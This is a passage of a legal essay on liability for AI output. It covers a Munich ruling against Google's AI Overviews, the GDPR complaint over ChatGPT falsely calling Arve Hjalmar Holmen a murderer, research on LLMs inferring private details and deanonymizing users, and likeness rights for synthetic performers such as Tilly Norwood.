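Google's lawyers told the Munich court that liability would make it impossible to use AI in search, but they offered no evidence for this. Admittedly, no company can have people read every answer before it appears. Google says that the vast majority of its overviews are accurate, but that doesn't help a person described in an inaccurate one. If a company showed a billion overviews a day and 99.9% were correct, a million would still contain errors. Bonk (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*, mentions a study that found Google's overviews regularly include facts their cited sources don't support.

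Most of those errors would defame nobody, because they would concern things like opening hours or cooking times, so an operator could concentrate its checks on accusations of crime, fraud or professional misconduct. Liability would still be a real burden on the operator, but without it the burden falls on whichever small business or musician the system confuses with somebody else, and they can't prevent the error.

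I find the worry about lost information more serious. Manic (2026), in *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says*, expects answer engines to become cautious and stop naming businesses whose identity is ambiguous. A publisher with a name like a scammer's might welcome that, but a new company that customers can find only through search might not. Real scammers would also benefit, since they can send the same indignant letters as the Munich publishers. An operator will tend to delete accusations if it faces a €250,000 fine for repeating a false one and no penalty for deleting a true one.

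The Munich court's treatment of reviews makes this worse. Customers often have no proof beyond their own experience, but a shopper would still want to know that forty of them had the same complaint. If Google must prove that each complaint is true, it will probably leave them out. I am also not persuaded that the opinion in the summary deserved less protection because an algorithm wrote it, since a warning is equally useful to readers whoever wrote it. A better rule would let operators report what reviewers said if they attribute it to the reviewers and do not exaggerate it. That rule would not affect the publishers' main claim, because no reviewer had linked them to the two firms.

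American law already has a compromise on damages, because it requires fault. An operator that checks serious accusations and responds promptly to complaints should usually avoid paying them. But victims like the doctor in Aachen need a quick correction more than money, and American courts are wary of ordering anybody not to speak. Some will prohibit a defendant from repeating a statement after finding it false, but reaching that finding can take years.

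### Orders against answers that keep changing

Google generates its overviews anew for each search, so even a quick court order may target harmful text that would never have appeared again. Google argued in Munich that the texts had already disappeared and there was nothing left to prohibit. The judges disagreed because the accusations might return, and Google had not signed a binding promise to pay a penalty if they did.

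The order prohibits eight claims about the publishing house and seven about its subsidiary, as they appeared in the two overviews. German courts usually extend such orders to later statements with the same core meaning, so Google cannot avoid the order by changing a few words. A new overview saying that many of the shop's customers end up with subscriptions they never knowingly ordered would almost certainly violate it. A statement that reviewers find the subscriptions hard to cancel probably would not, since that is a different and possibly true complaint. It is less clear whether the order would cover an overview that mentioned the shop in the same paragraph as the two firms without asserting a connection.

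Keene alleges in his amended complaint that overviews in the summer of 2026 said he was serving a life sentence in a North Carolina prison, then called him a successful drug and gun dealer, and in September called him a former drug kingpin. An order against the murder claim would cover none of these later descriptions except perhaps the life sentence. He would have to go back to court for each new accusation, while the system produces them at no extra cost to Google.

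The order is more useful as a threat, because Google can't predict the next wording and the safest way to comply is to stop showing overviews when somebody searches for the shop's name together with words like "scam". Stability did something similar when it blocked the prompts that Getty had identified. Blocking protects the victim whatever the model might have written, and the operator can do it without knowing which sources caused the error. It also removes any accurate answer to the same question, although the ordinary links remain.

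None of this corrects the underlying confusion, which may return when somebody phrases the search differently. People in the European Union can also demand that a company correct false data about them, as the Norwegian Arve Hjalmar Holmen did after ChatGPT described him as a murderer. That right covers the information rather than one sentence, so it seems better suited to answers that change every time, provided somebody can find the information to correct.

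## Privacy: the Holmen complaint against ChatGPT and facts inferred from many places

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. The answer described a man from Trondheim who had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, and tried to murder a third. According to the answer, the boys had died in a pond near their home in December 2020, and a court had given their father 21 years in prison, the longest sentence in Norway. Nobody has ever accused the real Holmen of a crime. But he does come from Trondheim and have three sons, whose ages are spaced much like those in the story.

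In March 2025 noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, complained on Holmen's behalf to Norway's data protection authority. Norway is outside the European Union but applies the GDPR. noyb (2025) asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the output and fine-tune its model (train it further) until it produced accurate results about him. The group also asked for a temporary limit on OpenAI's use of his data, and a fine.

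Outsiders have only a screenshot of the accusation. The Decoder, a news site about AI, could not get the same story from ChatGPT or four rival chatbots, but this proves little because ChatGPT's wording is partly random and OpenAI had changed the product in the meantime. The Decoder also reported that Holmen had asked about his brother earlier in the same chat, which noyb has not published in full. Those earlier questions may have supplied some of the true details, though the accusation would still be false. noyb says that ChatGPT's memory of previous chats was switched off and that the false answer also appeared in other accounts, but it has not shared evidence of this.

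### From Oslo to Dublin

No regulator has ruled on the complaint, which noyb still listed as pending in late November 2026, twenty months after filing it. The regulator in the country where a company has its main European establishment normally leads the case, and OpenAI opened an office in Dublin in September 2023. noyb argued that the office was a formality. It had found only 22 employees there on LinkedIn, mostly in sales and customer support, and believed the decisions about the model were made in the United States. The case moved to Ireland anyway. The last entry in noyb's log, from June 30, 2025, is an update from the Irish Data Protection Commission as the lead authority.

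An earlier complaint took the same route. In April 2024, noyb complained to the Austrian authority that ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure, whom Fortune (2024) identified as Max Schrems, the lawyer who founded noyb. The authority tried to settle the matter, then concluded that it could not decide it alone. According to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the complaint reached a complaint-handling unit in Ireland in January 2025 and was still pending that December.

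### Accuracy, correction, deletion and access

noyb based Holmen's complaint only on accuracy. A controller must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate personal data without delay. This duty suits a composite well, because it applies to OpenAI whether or not anybody can explain how the story arose.

OpenAI warns users that its output may not accurately reflect real people. noyb goes too far in treating the warning as an admission that OpenAI can't comply with the law, because the law requires reasonable steps, not perfection. OpenAI's later improvement may be better evidence against the company. The chatbot now searches the web when somebody asks about a person, and noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT no longer calls Holmen a murderer. A regulator could ask why OpenAI let its model describe private individuals before it had such a check.

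The right to rectification is hard to apply to a model because it has no entry under a person's name. OpenAI told noyb that it couldn't correct Schrems's birthday and could only block the data for certain prompts. Researchers had already found a way to edit some facts, however. The method, described in *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (Binns and Edwards, 2024), finds where a model represents a fact, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, and changes the weights there. The edited model gives the new answer even if a user asks about a famous iron lattice tower without naming it, but the edit can make the model worse at other things.

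Such a method might fix Schrems's birthday, but it suits Holmen's case poorly. As far as anyone knows, no document connected him with a murder. The model probably began a short biography in the style of a news report and filled it with the kinds of events that make unknown people newsworthy. If so, there was no stored error to edit. The right correction would be for the model to answer that it has no reliable information about him, which would require changing how it treats thousands of unfamiliar names.

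Operators have responded to demands for erasure mostly with filters. The privacy consultant Alexander Hanff found in 2023 that ChatGPT was telling people he was dead, and asked OpenAI to erase his data. OpenAI apparently blocked prompts that mentioned his name. Hanff replied that this was not erasure and demanded that the company delete GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI did not delete them. Binns and Edwards agree that a filter is a weak remedy. A user can describe a person without naming him, and a filter on a common name also blocks accurate answers about everyone else who has it.

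Retraining the model without the person's data would be thorough but very expensive. Cheaper methods, called machine unlearning, are meant to remove the influence of particular data from a finished model. They also make the model less useful, and Binns and Edwards expect serious damage if hundreds of thousands of people ask to be removed. Google received about three million requests in the first five years after Europeans gained the right to have search results about them removed. Unlearning should work best for people like Binns, an Oxford computer scientist who appears online often enough for a model to recognize him but not so often that removing him is unmanageable.

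Unlearning one person's data may also make other people's data easier to extract, according to research cited in Pesch's (2025) *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten*. Pesch, a law professor at Erlangen-Nuremberg, therefore accepts that a filter may sometimes be adequate. That seems right for a false claim that the model rarely produces, but less convincing for a memorized home address, which anyone who gets around the filter can still obtain.

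The right of access entitles people to a copy of their data and, if it came from somebody else, to "any available information as to their source". The word "available" limits what Holmen could learn. OpenAI could search its logs for his earlier questions and its training files for his name, if it has kept them, but it could not name a source for the murder claim because there probably was none. People have struggled to get even simpler information. The privacy researcher Lukasz Olejnik complained to the Polish authority after OpenAI failed to tell him how it had used his data for training, and noyb logged OpenAI's reply to Schrems as apparently incomplete. In its press release, noyb accused OpenAI of ignoring the right of access, although the Holmen complaint does not rely on it.

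### Whether a model contains personal data

These rights can reach the weights only if the weights contain personal data. The Hamburg data protection authority (HmbBfDI) denied that they do in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (July 2024). It explained that a model breaks text into fragments called tokens and learns how often they follow each other in various contexts. The name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The regulator concluded that a fragment such as "ller" points to nobody, unlike a library card number or a vehicle identification number, which points to one person or object.

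Under European case law, data are personal only if somebody could identify the person by lawful means and without disproportionate effort. Researchers had extracted personal data from models, but the Hamburg regulator thought their attacks took too much effort to meet this test. The regulator concluded that people could demand correction or erasure of a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not of the model inside it. On this view, a company that uses a model is not responsible if the developer trained it illegally.

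Binns and Edwards dispute the argument about fragments. OpenAI's GPT-4 treats "Müller" as a single token, but it represents the name differently depending on the words around it, so it can distinguish Gerd Müller from Thomas Müller, two different footballers. They also compare the weights to an encrypted file, which remains personal data although nobody can read it directly. The Hamburg regulator had already answered this comparison, arguing that a key completely restores an encrypted text, while nothing does the same for a model's training data. That is true, but data can be personal without being completely recoverable. A heavily compressed photograph has permanently lost most of its detail, and it is still personal data if the face is recognizable.

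The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) took a position between the two in December 2024. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* treats a model as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it, or of getting such data from a query, even by accident, is insignificant. Regulators must consider all the means that people are reasonably likely to use, and the developer has to supply the evidence. A model built to provide personal data, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, can never be anonymous.

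The Swiss law firm VISCHER (2024) had proposed a narrower version of this idea, in which the answer depends on the prompts people are likely to use in a given application. A model that only transcribes voice messages might pass, while the same model in a public chatbot would not. Pesch applies the same distinction but thinks publicly available general-purpose models clearly fail, because a prompt as simple as "Who is..." can bring up training data. Her point also undermines the Hamburg regulator's claim about effort, at least for well-known people.

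In May 2025, a consumer agency asked a higher regional court in Cologne to stop Meta from training its models on public Facebook and Instagram posts. According to Pesch, in *AI hot mess*, the head of the Hamburg authority abandoned his earlier view at the hearing. She relies on two people who attended, one of them from the agency's side. The official minutes record only that the head of the authority made a statement.

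The Cologne court refused to stop Meta, holding that training was necessary for the company's legitimate interest in developing AI and that users' rights did not outweigh this interest (Freshfields, 2025). The ruling was about whether Meta could use the posts, so it doesn't decide what an injured person can demand once the model is trained. Pesch objects that the judges relied on informal statements from a Meta manager and a one-page press release from the Irish regulator. The judges were deciding an emergency application, which partly explains the thin evidence and makes the ruling a poor guide to other cases. Governments may change the rules before the courts settle the matter. noyb's *EU Member States plan “digital expropriation” of Europeans* criticizes a leaked proposal by Ireland, which it says would put AI companies' interest in profit ahead of fundamental rights.

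The dispute over whether model weights contain personal data matters less to Holmen than to someone whose data a model has memorized. Even the Hamburg regulator accepted that people have rights over outputs. The EDPB's anonymity test protects people whose data the developer used for training, and Holmen may not have been one of them. A model could pass the test and still produce a false murder accusation against someone who was not in its training data.

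Binns and Edwards concede too much when they suggest that a model's output refers to nobody, and so is not personal data, if its training data included no Mia Müller and it writes that she lied only because other Mias and Müllers appeared there in similar sentences. That may be right for a common name in a made-up sentence. But Holmen typed his rare full name, and the answer placed him in his own city with the right number of sons, so anyone who knew him would have recognized him. The GDPR defines personal data by the person they relate to, and a false statement can relate to someone even if it did not come from a record about him. The EDPB supports this reading, since it counts inaccurate data that a model has inferred statistically as personal data.

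### Data protection compared with libel

A website called The Enlightened Mindset published a quotation attributed to Binns about whether a robot could replace an actor in the Harry Potter films. He had never spoken to the site, and it gave the wrong university for him. He and Edwards suspect that a language model wrote the quotation, and they use the incident to compare the two laws.

They consider libel a possible but not ideal remedy. Libel law varies widely between countries, suing is expensive, and it mainly leads to damages, while somebody in Binns's position wants the false statements to stop. They also cite a 2009 English case in which Google's search previews had linked a training company with the word "scam". The judge held that Google was not the publisher because software had produced the previews. The Munich court took a very different view of a similar accusation in 2026, so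 a victim's chances still depend heavily on where the case is heard.

Data protection law imposes a duty of accuracy on the controller from the start, and a regulator can enforce it at public expense. It also covers Holmen's situation, which libel law might not. A libel claimant must show that somebody else received the statement, and Holmen seems to have been the only reader until he made it public. He told noyb he was frightened that someone might read the story and believe it, and the GDPR does not require him to wait for that to happen.

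But libel and its German equivalents have been much faster. The Munich publishers had a court order about four months after their first search, while Holmen has waited twenty months for a regulator's decision. The GDPR also lets individuals sue a controller directly, so part of the delay comes from choosing to go through a regulator. But most people can't afford to sue OpenAI, and a free procedure helps them little if it takes years.

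### Harmless posts and private facts

A complaint about accuracy doesn't help when a model reveals something true. In 2023, Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested whether language models could infer private details from ordinary writing. The EDPB cites their study, *Beyond Memorization*, in a footnote. In one of their examples, the writer complains about waiting at an intersection to make a "hook turn", and the model infers that the writer lives in Melbourne, a city known for this unusual way of turning right.

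The researchers used several hundred real Reddit profiles and asked the models for details such as location, income, age and sex. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and one of its top three was right about 95% of the time. It was roughly 240 times faster than people and cost about a hundredth as much. The correct answers came from people who had studied the profiles, so the 85% measures agreement with careful readers, not official records. Removing names and other obvious identifiers from the text did not stop the models from inferring personal details.

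Newer experiments go beyond guessing personal details to identifying the person. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Simon Lermen and colleagues matched pseudonymous accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, with LinkedIn profiles, and matched separate sets of Reddit posts by the same user. At a setting where nine out of ten proposed matches were correct, their best system found 68% of the true pairs, while the best older method found almost none. The researchers could check the Hacker News matches because those users had mentioned their other profiles, so the test covered people who were not trying very hard to hide. People who deliberately keep two identities apart would probably be harder to match.

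Neither study estimates the chance that a stranger could identify a randomly chosen internet user. But together with Ko and colleagues' tests on search histories and film ratings, they show that identifying someone no longer requires a specialist or a prepared database.

Erasing a post often won't prevent the inference. Suppose a woman writes under a pseudonym in a city of 200,000 adults, and her posts reveal that she is a vet, has twins, grew up abroad and plays handball. One adult in 2,000 there is a vet, one in 50 has twins, one in 10 grew up abroad and one in 50 plays handball. The city therefore has 100 vets. If the traits are independent, about two of those vets have twins, and the chance that anyone else fits all four clues is less than 1%.

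She has the forum delete her post about the twins. On average, the remaining clues fit only 0.2 other people, so she is still probably the only match. Deleting the handball post instead has the same result, and deleting the one about her childhood helps even less. Deleting the post about her work would help, because about eight other people fit the rest, but she may have mentioned animals or night shifts in dozens of other posts. The handball club may have published a team photograph that she can't delete. As with the painters in the MIT experiment, removing any one source can leave the result unchanged because the others make up for it.

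The law covers the conclusion once a model has produced it. Pesch notes that the EU's highest court extends the special protection for sensitive data, such as health and sexual orientation, to information that reveals it only indirectly. But it is hard to find somebody to hold responsible before the harm occurs. The forum holds a post about handball, the club holds a photograph, and neither holds the woman's name next to her private remarks. A user who asks a chatbot to connect these pieces may be exempt from the GDPR if the purpose is purely personal, which leaves the operator as the one to hold responsible. The right to rectification doesn't help, because the inference is correct.

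### Solove on aggregation

The American legal scholar Daniel Solove calls this problem aggregation, one of sixteen types of privacy violation he lists in *A Taxonomy of Privacy* (2006). Aggregation means gathering separate pieces of information about a person. Solove argues that it is harmful in itself, even if each piece was harmless and lawfully available, because the combination can reveal things the person did not expect to reveal when sharing the pieces. The vet accepted that other forum users would know she played handball, but not that her employer would read what she wrote about her marriage.

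Solove also warns that a compilation can mislead because it takes information out of context and leaves gaps. A search history about cancer might belong to a patient, a nurse or a novelist. This connects the vet's problem with Holmen's, since true details about Holmen's city and three sons made an invented story about him more believable.

In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), reporters wanted the FBI's criminal record on a particular man. The US Supreme Court held that he had a privacy interest in the compilation even though much of it was already public in courthouses around the country, because scattered records are hard to find. The Court thereby rejected a version of the obvious objection that someone who combines public facts discloses no secret and only draws a conclusion. On this view, a law against drawing conclusions would be intolerable, since journalists and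 fraud investigators do it for a living.

The effort needed to identify someone from scattered posts used to protect people without any law. An employer could have spent weeks reading forums to identify an applicant, but almost none did. If a model can do the same work in minutes for a few dollars, the information is no more public than before, but it is much easier to obtain. That is the best argument for treating aggregation as a separate harm. It also suggests a rule that restricts cheap, automatic identification without stopping a reporter from investigating one official.

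### Duties that need no source

European law already has a model for such a rule. In *Google Spain* (2014), the EU's highest court held that a person could require Google to remove certain links from the results of a search for their name, even if the pages stayed online lawfully. One reason was that such a search gives anyone a structured overview of a person's life that would be hard to assemble without a search engine. This is close to Solove's argument. The court also gave Google a duty separate from that of the websites.

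The remedy in that case works much like a filter on a name, which complicates noyb's position that blocking an output is never enough. A filter works less well on a chatbot, because people can phrase a question in many ways and because the name is often the answer rather than the query. But a regulator could order OpenAI to ensure that ChatGPT stops accusing Holmen of murder, to test this with many different questions, and to repeat the tests for each new model. OpenAI could then choose between filtering, editing and retraining according to which worked.

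A stricter duty would prevent many such stories. Operators would have to stop their public chatbots from making serious claims about private individuals without first retrieving a page that supports them. Holmen would have received a short answer saying that nothing reliable was available. The duty would shift the work of finding a source from the victim to the operator. Users would lose little, since there is rarely much to report about someone whom no reliable page describes. The duty would not protect people from false pages or from summaries that misstate accurate ones.

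Inference needs a different safeguard. Operators can train their systems to refuse requests to unmask an anonymous writer, but that is not enough when a system names someone without being asked, as Ko's agent sometimes did. Operators could also check answers for names of people who appear in neither the user's question nor the user's documents, and withhold any name the task didn't require. This would sometimes hinder historians and fraud investigators, so operators could allow exceptions for them. It would not stop someone running a freely downloadable model on their own computer.

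Regulators would need evidence that these safeguards work. The GDPR requires controllers to be able to demonstrate compliance, and Pesch wants authorities to insist on research results rather than assertions. An operator could ask its system about several thousand ordinary people who had agreed to take part, and publish how often it made up a crime or revealed something they had kept private. The EDPB already expects similar documentation from developers who say their models are anonymous.

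Binns and Edwards propose going beyond individual rights by giving developers, and companies that use their models, a public duty to take reasonable care not to pollute public information with invented claims. They compare this to environmental law, where a regulator can act against a polluter before any particular neighbor proves an injury. The duty is vague and would be hard to enforce without agreed limits, such as a maximum rate of false accusations. But it wouldn't depend on victims finding out. Holmen learned of the story only because he asked ChatGPT about himself, and most people will never see what a chatbot tells others about them.

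## Likeness rights: synthetic performers who resemble no one in particular

Tilly Norwood is an AI-generated character that its makers present as an actress. It has a face, a voice and social media accounts, but no human plays it. It debuted in a short teaser video in July 2025, according to Sobhanian's *Tilly Norwood*. Eline van der Velden, who runs the London studio Particle6, created it, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘AI actor’ Tilly Norwood stirs outrage in Hollywood* (2025) attributes it to a company named Xicoia. That September, at the Zurich Summit, a film industry conference, van der Velden hinted that Norwood would soon have an agent.

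SAG-AFTRA, the American screen actors' union, responded on September 30 in a statement that TheWrap published in *SAG-AFTRA Refutes the Idea of ‘AI Actors’ Like Tilly Norwood*. The union described Norwood as the output of a program trained on the work of countless professionals and said such characters use "stolen performances to put actors out of work". Van der Velden had written on social media that Norwood represented "experimentation, not substitution", according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Generated Actress Draws a Rebuke From Actors Union* (2025). On the character's website, *Tilly Norwood*, Particle6 now describes it as an "awareness project" and calls for rules on consent, likeness, credit and disclosure. Norwood's first feature film, *Misaligned*, is still in development. Pierrepont (2026), in *AI actor Tilly Norwood set for debut amid controversy*, reports that Norwood will play an AI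 with no life experience of its own but access to everyone else's, which is close to the union's complaint.

Even if the union is right about the training, it is hard to say which performer could sue. Holmen could complain about ChatGPT's murder story because it named him, but no real performer's name is attached to Norwood's face. Michigan Public (2025) described the character as a brunette "with the Margot Robbie smile", but people who notice the smile do not think they are watching Robbie. One performer, the Scottish actor Briony Monroe, said in 2025 that she recognized her own features and mannerisms in Norwood. The British union Equity backed her, and Particle6 denied using her image. Her position is difficult partly because Britain has no general likeness right, so she would have to rely on data protection law or argue that the public thought she had endorsed the character.

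### What a likeness right protects

A likeness right lets people control certain uses of their recognizable identity, such as their name, face or voice. Americans usually call it the right of publicity, and its scope varies by state. Copyright protects a particular film or recording, and a studio normally owns the films its actors appear in. If Particle6's tools learned from those films, any copyright claim over the training would usually belong to the studios, not the actors SAG-AFTRA represents.

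A likeness claim can succeed even when nobody copied a recording. Ford's advertising agency wanted Bette Midler to sing in a commercial, and when she declined, it hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her. Although the agency had permission to use the song, an appeals court let Midler sue in *Midler v. Ford* (1988) because the agency had deliberately imitated a distinctive and widely known voice to sell cars.

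The claimant doesn't always need to be famous. In *Cohen v. Herbal Concepts* (1984), an advertisement showed a woman and her small daughter bathing in a stream, photographed from behind with no faces visible. The woman's husband recognized them, and New York's highest court thought this was enough for a jury to consider. But the court required that somebody could identify them from the picture itself.

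A likeness claim does not depend on how an image was made. If a generator blended 50,000 photographs into a portrait and viewers recognized a woman in it, she would have a claim without proving that any of the photographs were hers. This makes likeness law better suited to composites than copyright is, as long as the composite looks or sounds like a particular person.

### Two voice actors and their clones

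Paul Skye Lehrman and Linnea Sage, married voice actors in New York, had such a claim. Both had recorded scripts for anonymous clients on Fiverr, a freelance marketplace. Lehrman was told that his recordings were for academic research, and Sage that hers were test scripts for radio advertisements. In 2023 the couple were listening to a podcast about AI and the Hollywood strikes when a chatbot began answering questions in what they recognized as Lehrman's voice. They concluded that the voice came from Lovo, a California company that was selling clones of both their voices under the names "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman".

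In *Lehrman v. Lovo* (2025), Judge Paul Oetken dismissed most of the couple's copyright claims and rejected their trademark claims. Federal copyright in a recording covers the recorded sounds, not imitations of them, so it didn't cover new sentences spoken by a clone. But he let the couple proceed with their contract and consumer protection claims, and with a claim under New York's century-old privacy statute, which prohibits using a living person's name, picture or voice in advertising or trade without written consent. The ruling came before either side had tested its evidence, so the couple still have to prove their case.

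The statute suited these cases because each clone imitated one person, and that person could identify it. The contract claim matters more for blended voices. A client who promised to use a recording only for research and then trained a commercial product on it broke that promise, whether or not anyone could recognize the resulting voice.

### How recognizable is recognizable enough

Legislators have written several newer rules with AI in mind. They word the test of identifiability differently:

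| Rule | Test | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US NO FAKES Act | "readily identifiable as the voice or visual likeness of an individual" | Bill before the Senate |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | For voices, "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual" | In force since July 2024 |
| New York's 2021 law on deceased performers | "a reasonable observer would believe it is a performance by the individual" | In force; legislators strengthened the heirs' right of consent in December 2025 |
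| New York's law on synthetic performers in advertisements | "not recognizable as any identifiable natural performer" | In force since June 2026 |
| Denmark's likeness bill | A realistic digital imitation of a person's characteristics, such as face or voice | Introduced in October 2026 |

The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would create the first federal right of this kind. The bill defines a digital replica as a new, computer-generated and highly realistic representation that is readily identifiable as a particular person's voice or appearance, in a work where that person did not perform or where their performance was materially changed. People could sue whoever published an unauthorized replica, and a label admitting that AI made it would be no defense. A company that is not an online platform would owe at least $25,000 for each work. The bill also covers tools, but only if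 they are designed or marketed mainly to imitate a "specifically identified individual" or have little other commercial use. A general video generator that can produce Norwood would not meet that description.

The NO FAKES Act has now been introduced four times in about three years, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on June 18, 2026, as Senator Marsha Blackburn's office announced. Senator Ted Cruz blocked it on the Senate floor on September 30, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to introduce it a fifth time. The bill would not preempt the ELVIS Act, because it exempts state laws that existed on January 2, 2025. It might partly preempt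 New York's newer protections for heirs, which came after that date.

Denmark has taken a different route by proposing to put the protection into its copyright act, although a face is not a work. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), the draft would make unauthorized imitations illegal so that anyone imitated could use the procedures platforms have for removing illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act. Protection would last until 50 years after death and extend to foreigners. *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026), by the European Commission's IP Helpdesk, notes that the Commission sent comments on the draft in February. The government planned to start in July 2026, but no law had passed by then. The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, presented a new bill in October and hopes it will take effect at the new year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister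 vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026).

The replica rules all apply only to replicas of real people, and Norwood does not depict one. New York's advertising law does cover performers like Norwood, because it defines a synthetic performer as one who is not recognizable as any real person.

### A voice made from ten actors

Most disputes will fall between Lovo's clones and Norwood. Suppose a company creates a narrator's voice by blending recordings of ten actors in equal parts. Many voice generators represent a speaker as a list of a few hundred numbers, and a developer can blend speakers by averaging their lists.

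Each actor's voice can be described by how it differs from the average voice. Assuming these ten differences are equally large and unrelated to one another, the likeness between the blend and one actor can be scored from 0, for no relation, to 1, for a blend that differs from the average in exactly the way she does. The score is her share of the blend divided by the square root of the sum of the squared shares. For ten equal shares, that is 0.1 divided by 0.316, or 0.32.

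Now let one actor, Dana, supply more, while the other nine split the rest equally:

| Dana's share | Her score | How far the blend is from an average voice (a single actor = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 25% | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| 80% | 0.997 | 0.80 |

In the equal blend, every actor scores the same, and the voice has lost most of what made each of them distinctive. Listeners would hear a pleasant voice they didn't recognize. When Dana's share is a quarter, what distinguishes the blend already comes mostly from her, but it is so faint that few listeners would notice. At 80%, the voice is Dana's with some of its character lost, and people who know her work would probably name her.

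The table's arithmetic doesn't show when listeners would recognize a voice. Experiments on faces suggest that recognition changes fairly abruptly. In *Categorical effects in the perception of faces* (1995), Beale and Keil used pictures that turned one famous face into another by small steps, and viewers tended to see one man and then the other, with a boundary near the middle. If voices behave similarly, listeners would start to name Dana when she made up around half of the blend. The boundary would be lower if the blend preserved a rare rasp or a famous way of pausing, and higher if she sounded like many other people. Her share of the recordings is also a poor guide to whether listeners would recognize her, since a company could train on 80 hours of Dana and 20 hours of the others and then set the blend to sound like somebody else.

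A listening test would be better evidence than the percentages. Dana's lawyers could recruit 200 people who know her work, play the company's voice to half of them, and ask whether they recognize anyone. The other half would hear the same blend rebuilt without her recordings. Dai and Gifford ran this kind of removal test on people's photographs, and it is practical here because there are only ten sources. If 58 of the first hundred listeners named Dana and nine of the second hundred did, 49 percent would have recognized her because of her recordings. Lawyers in trademark cases subtract a control group in the same way. Legislators have set no percentage for likeness, so a judge or jury would have to decide whether 49 percent was enough, and whether it should matter that only fans could recognize her.

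The company's records matter as well. The NO FAKES bill would make such a company liable only if it knew, or deliberately avoided knowing, that it was using an unauthorized replica. A file that sets Dana at 80%, or a brief asking for "a Dana type", would make that hard to deny. The makers of the equal blend could truthfully say they had nobody in mind. None of the ten actors who helped to make that voice could bring a likeness claim over it.

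### Why not give every contributor a claim

A legislature could close that gap by letting performers object to any character built partly from their work, but Robbie might then control a kind of smile. Judge Alex Kozinski warned of something similar after Vanna White, the hostess of the game show *Wheel of Fortune*, sued Samsung over an advertisement that showed a robot in a blond wig and evening gown beside a game board. An appeals court let her sue in 1992, and Kozinski objected that celebrities would own anything that reminded the public of them. White had a better argument than he allowed, because the robot was plainly meant to evoke her. But an actor who contributed a thousandth of a synthetic face could not argue that it was meant to evoke her, and she would be claiming a type that many living women share.

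Free expression is another reason for caution. The NO FAKES bill exempts news, documentary, satire and parody, as well as fleeting uses. The Danish bill also allows satire and political criticism, except where they amount to misinformation that seriously endangers others, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). These exceptions assume an identifiable critic and an identifiable target. If likeness rights covered blends, thousands of people might each be able to block a fictional character that comments on none of them. Novelists have always based characters on people they met, and they aren't generally expected to get those people's approval.

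Chance resemblance is a problem even under the narrow rules. If one woman in a million looks enough like Norwood to fool an acquaintance, there are about 4,000 such women in the world. New York's 2021 law handled this sensibly by requiring that an observer believe the performance was by the person portrayed "and no other individual". A face that fits 4,000 women equally well does not identify any one of them. NO FAKES has no such phrase. It requires knowledge, but a complaint can supply that, and platforms would have good reason to remove the material before checking the claim. An uploader who wanted an invented character restored would need a notarized statement and would then wait at least 14 days. The bill's penalty for knowingly false complaints would not deter a stranger who sincerely believed the face was hers.

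Resemblance can also come from another human being. In 2024 Scarlett Johansson, who had declined an offer to voice ChatGPT, complained that Sky, one of its voices, sounded eerily like her. OpenAI said that Sky belonged to a different actress speaking in her natural voice, but withdrew it anyway. A broad right for Johansson would have denied that actress work for sounding like herself. The offer to Johansson raised suspicion of imitation, while the casting records were evidence against it. Evidence of what a company was trying to imitate may therefore be the fairest way to separate copying from coincidence, but it is also the hardest evidence for outsiders to get.

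### Consent, contracts and labels

Rules that take effect before the blending serve performers better, and the obvious one is to require consent and payment for training. It addresses SAG-AFTRA's main complaint and works however unrecognizable the result is. But a studio often owns the footage, so performers have no right to refuse unless they bargain for one. The NO FAKES bill would require a license for a person's replica to be in writing, describe the intended uses and last no more than ten years, which would have helped Lehrman and Sage. A performer worried about blends also needs a contract that covers training, since a promise not to replicate her still permits a voice that is one-tenth hers. In Britain, Equity has threatened to have its members simultaneously demand that companies disclose the data they hold on them, which might at least reveal whose performances were used.

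Union contracts can cover synthetic performers directly. The A.V. Club's *SAG-AFTRA says AI "actor" Tilly Norwood is nothing of the sort* reports that producers who have signed with the union must give notice and bargain before using one. That duty depends on a casting decision, so nobody has to trace a face to its sources. The union's 2023 agreement with the studios also contained a rule that fits the Robbie comparison. If a producer typed a performer's name and one of her main facial features into a generator, and the new character's feature was recognizable as hers, the producer needed her consent, even if the rest of the face resembled nobody's. The prompt links the character to the performer, as it linked outputs to the artists whose names users typed into Runway's generator.

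These terms bind only the companies that sign them, and they leave the price to bargaining. Van der Velden told CBS News, in *Tilly Norwood's creator insists the AI actor is creating Hollywood jobs*, that the character generates work for people in the industry. That may be true of writers and animators, but it would not comfort an actor who lost the part. A flat fee for every synthetic role, an idea that people in Hollywood nicknamed the "Tilly tax", would pay performers as a group without anyone having to identify whose faces were used.

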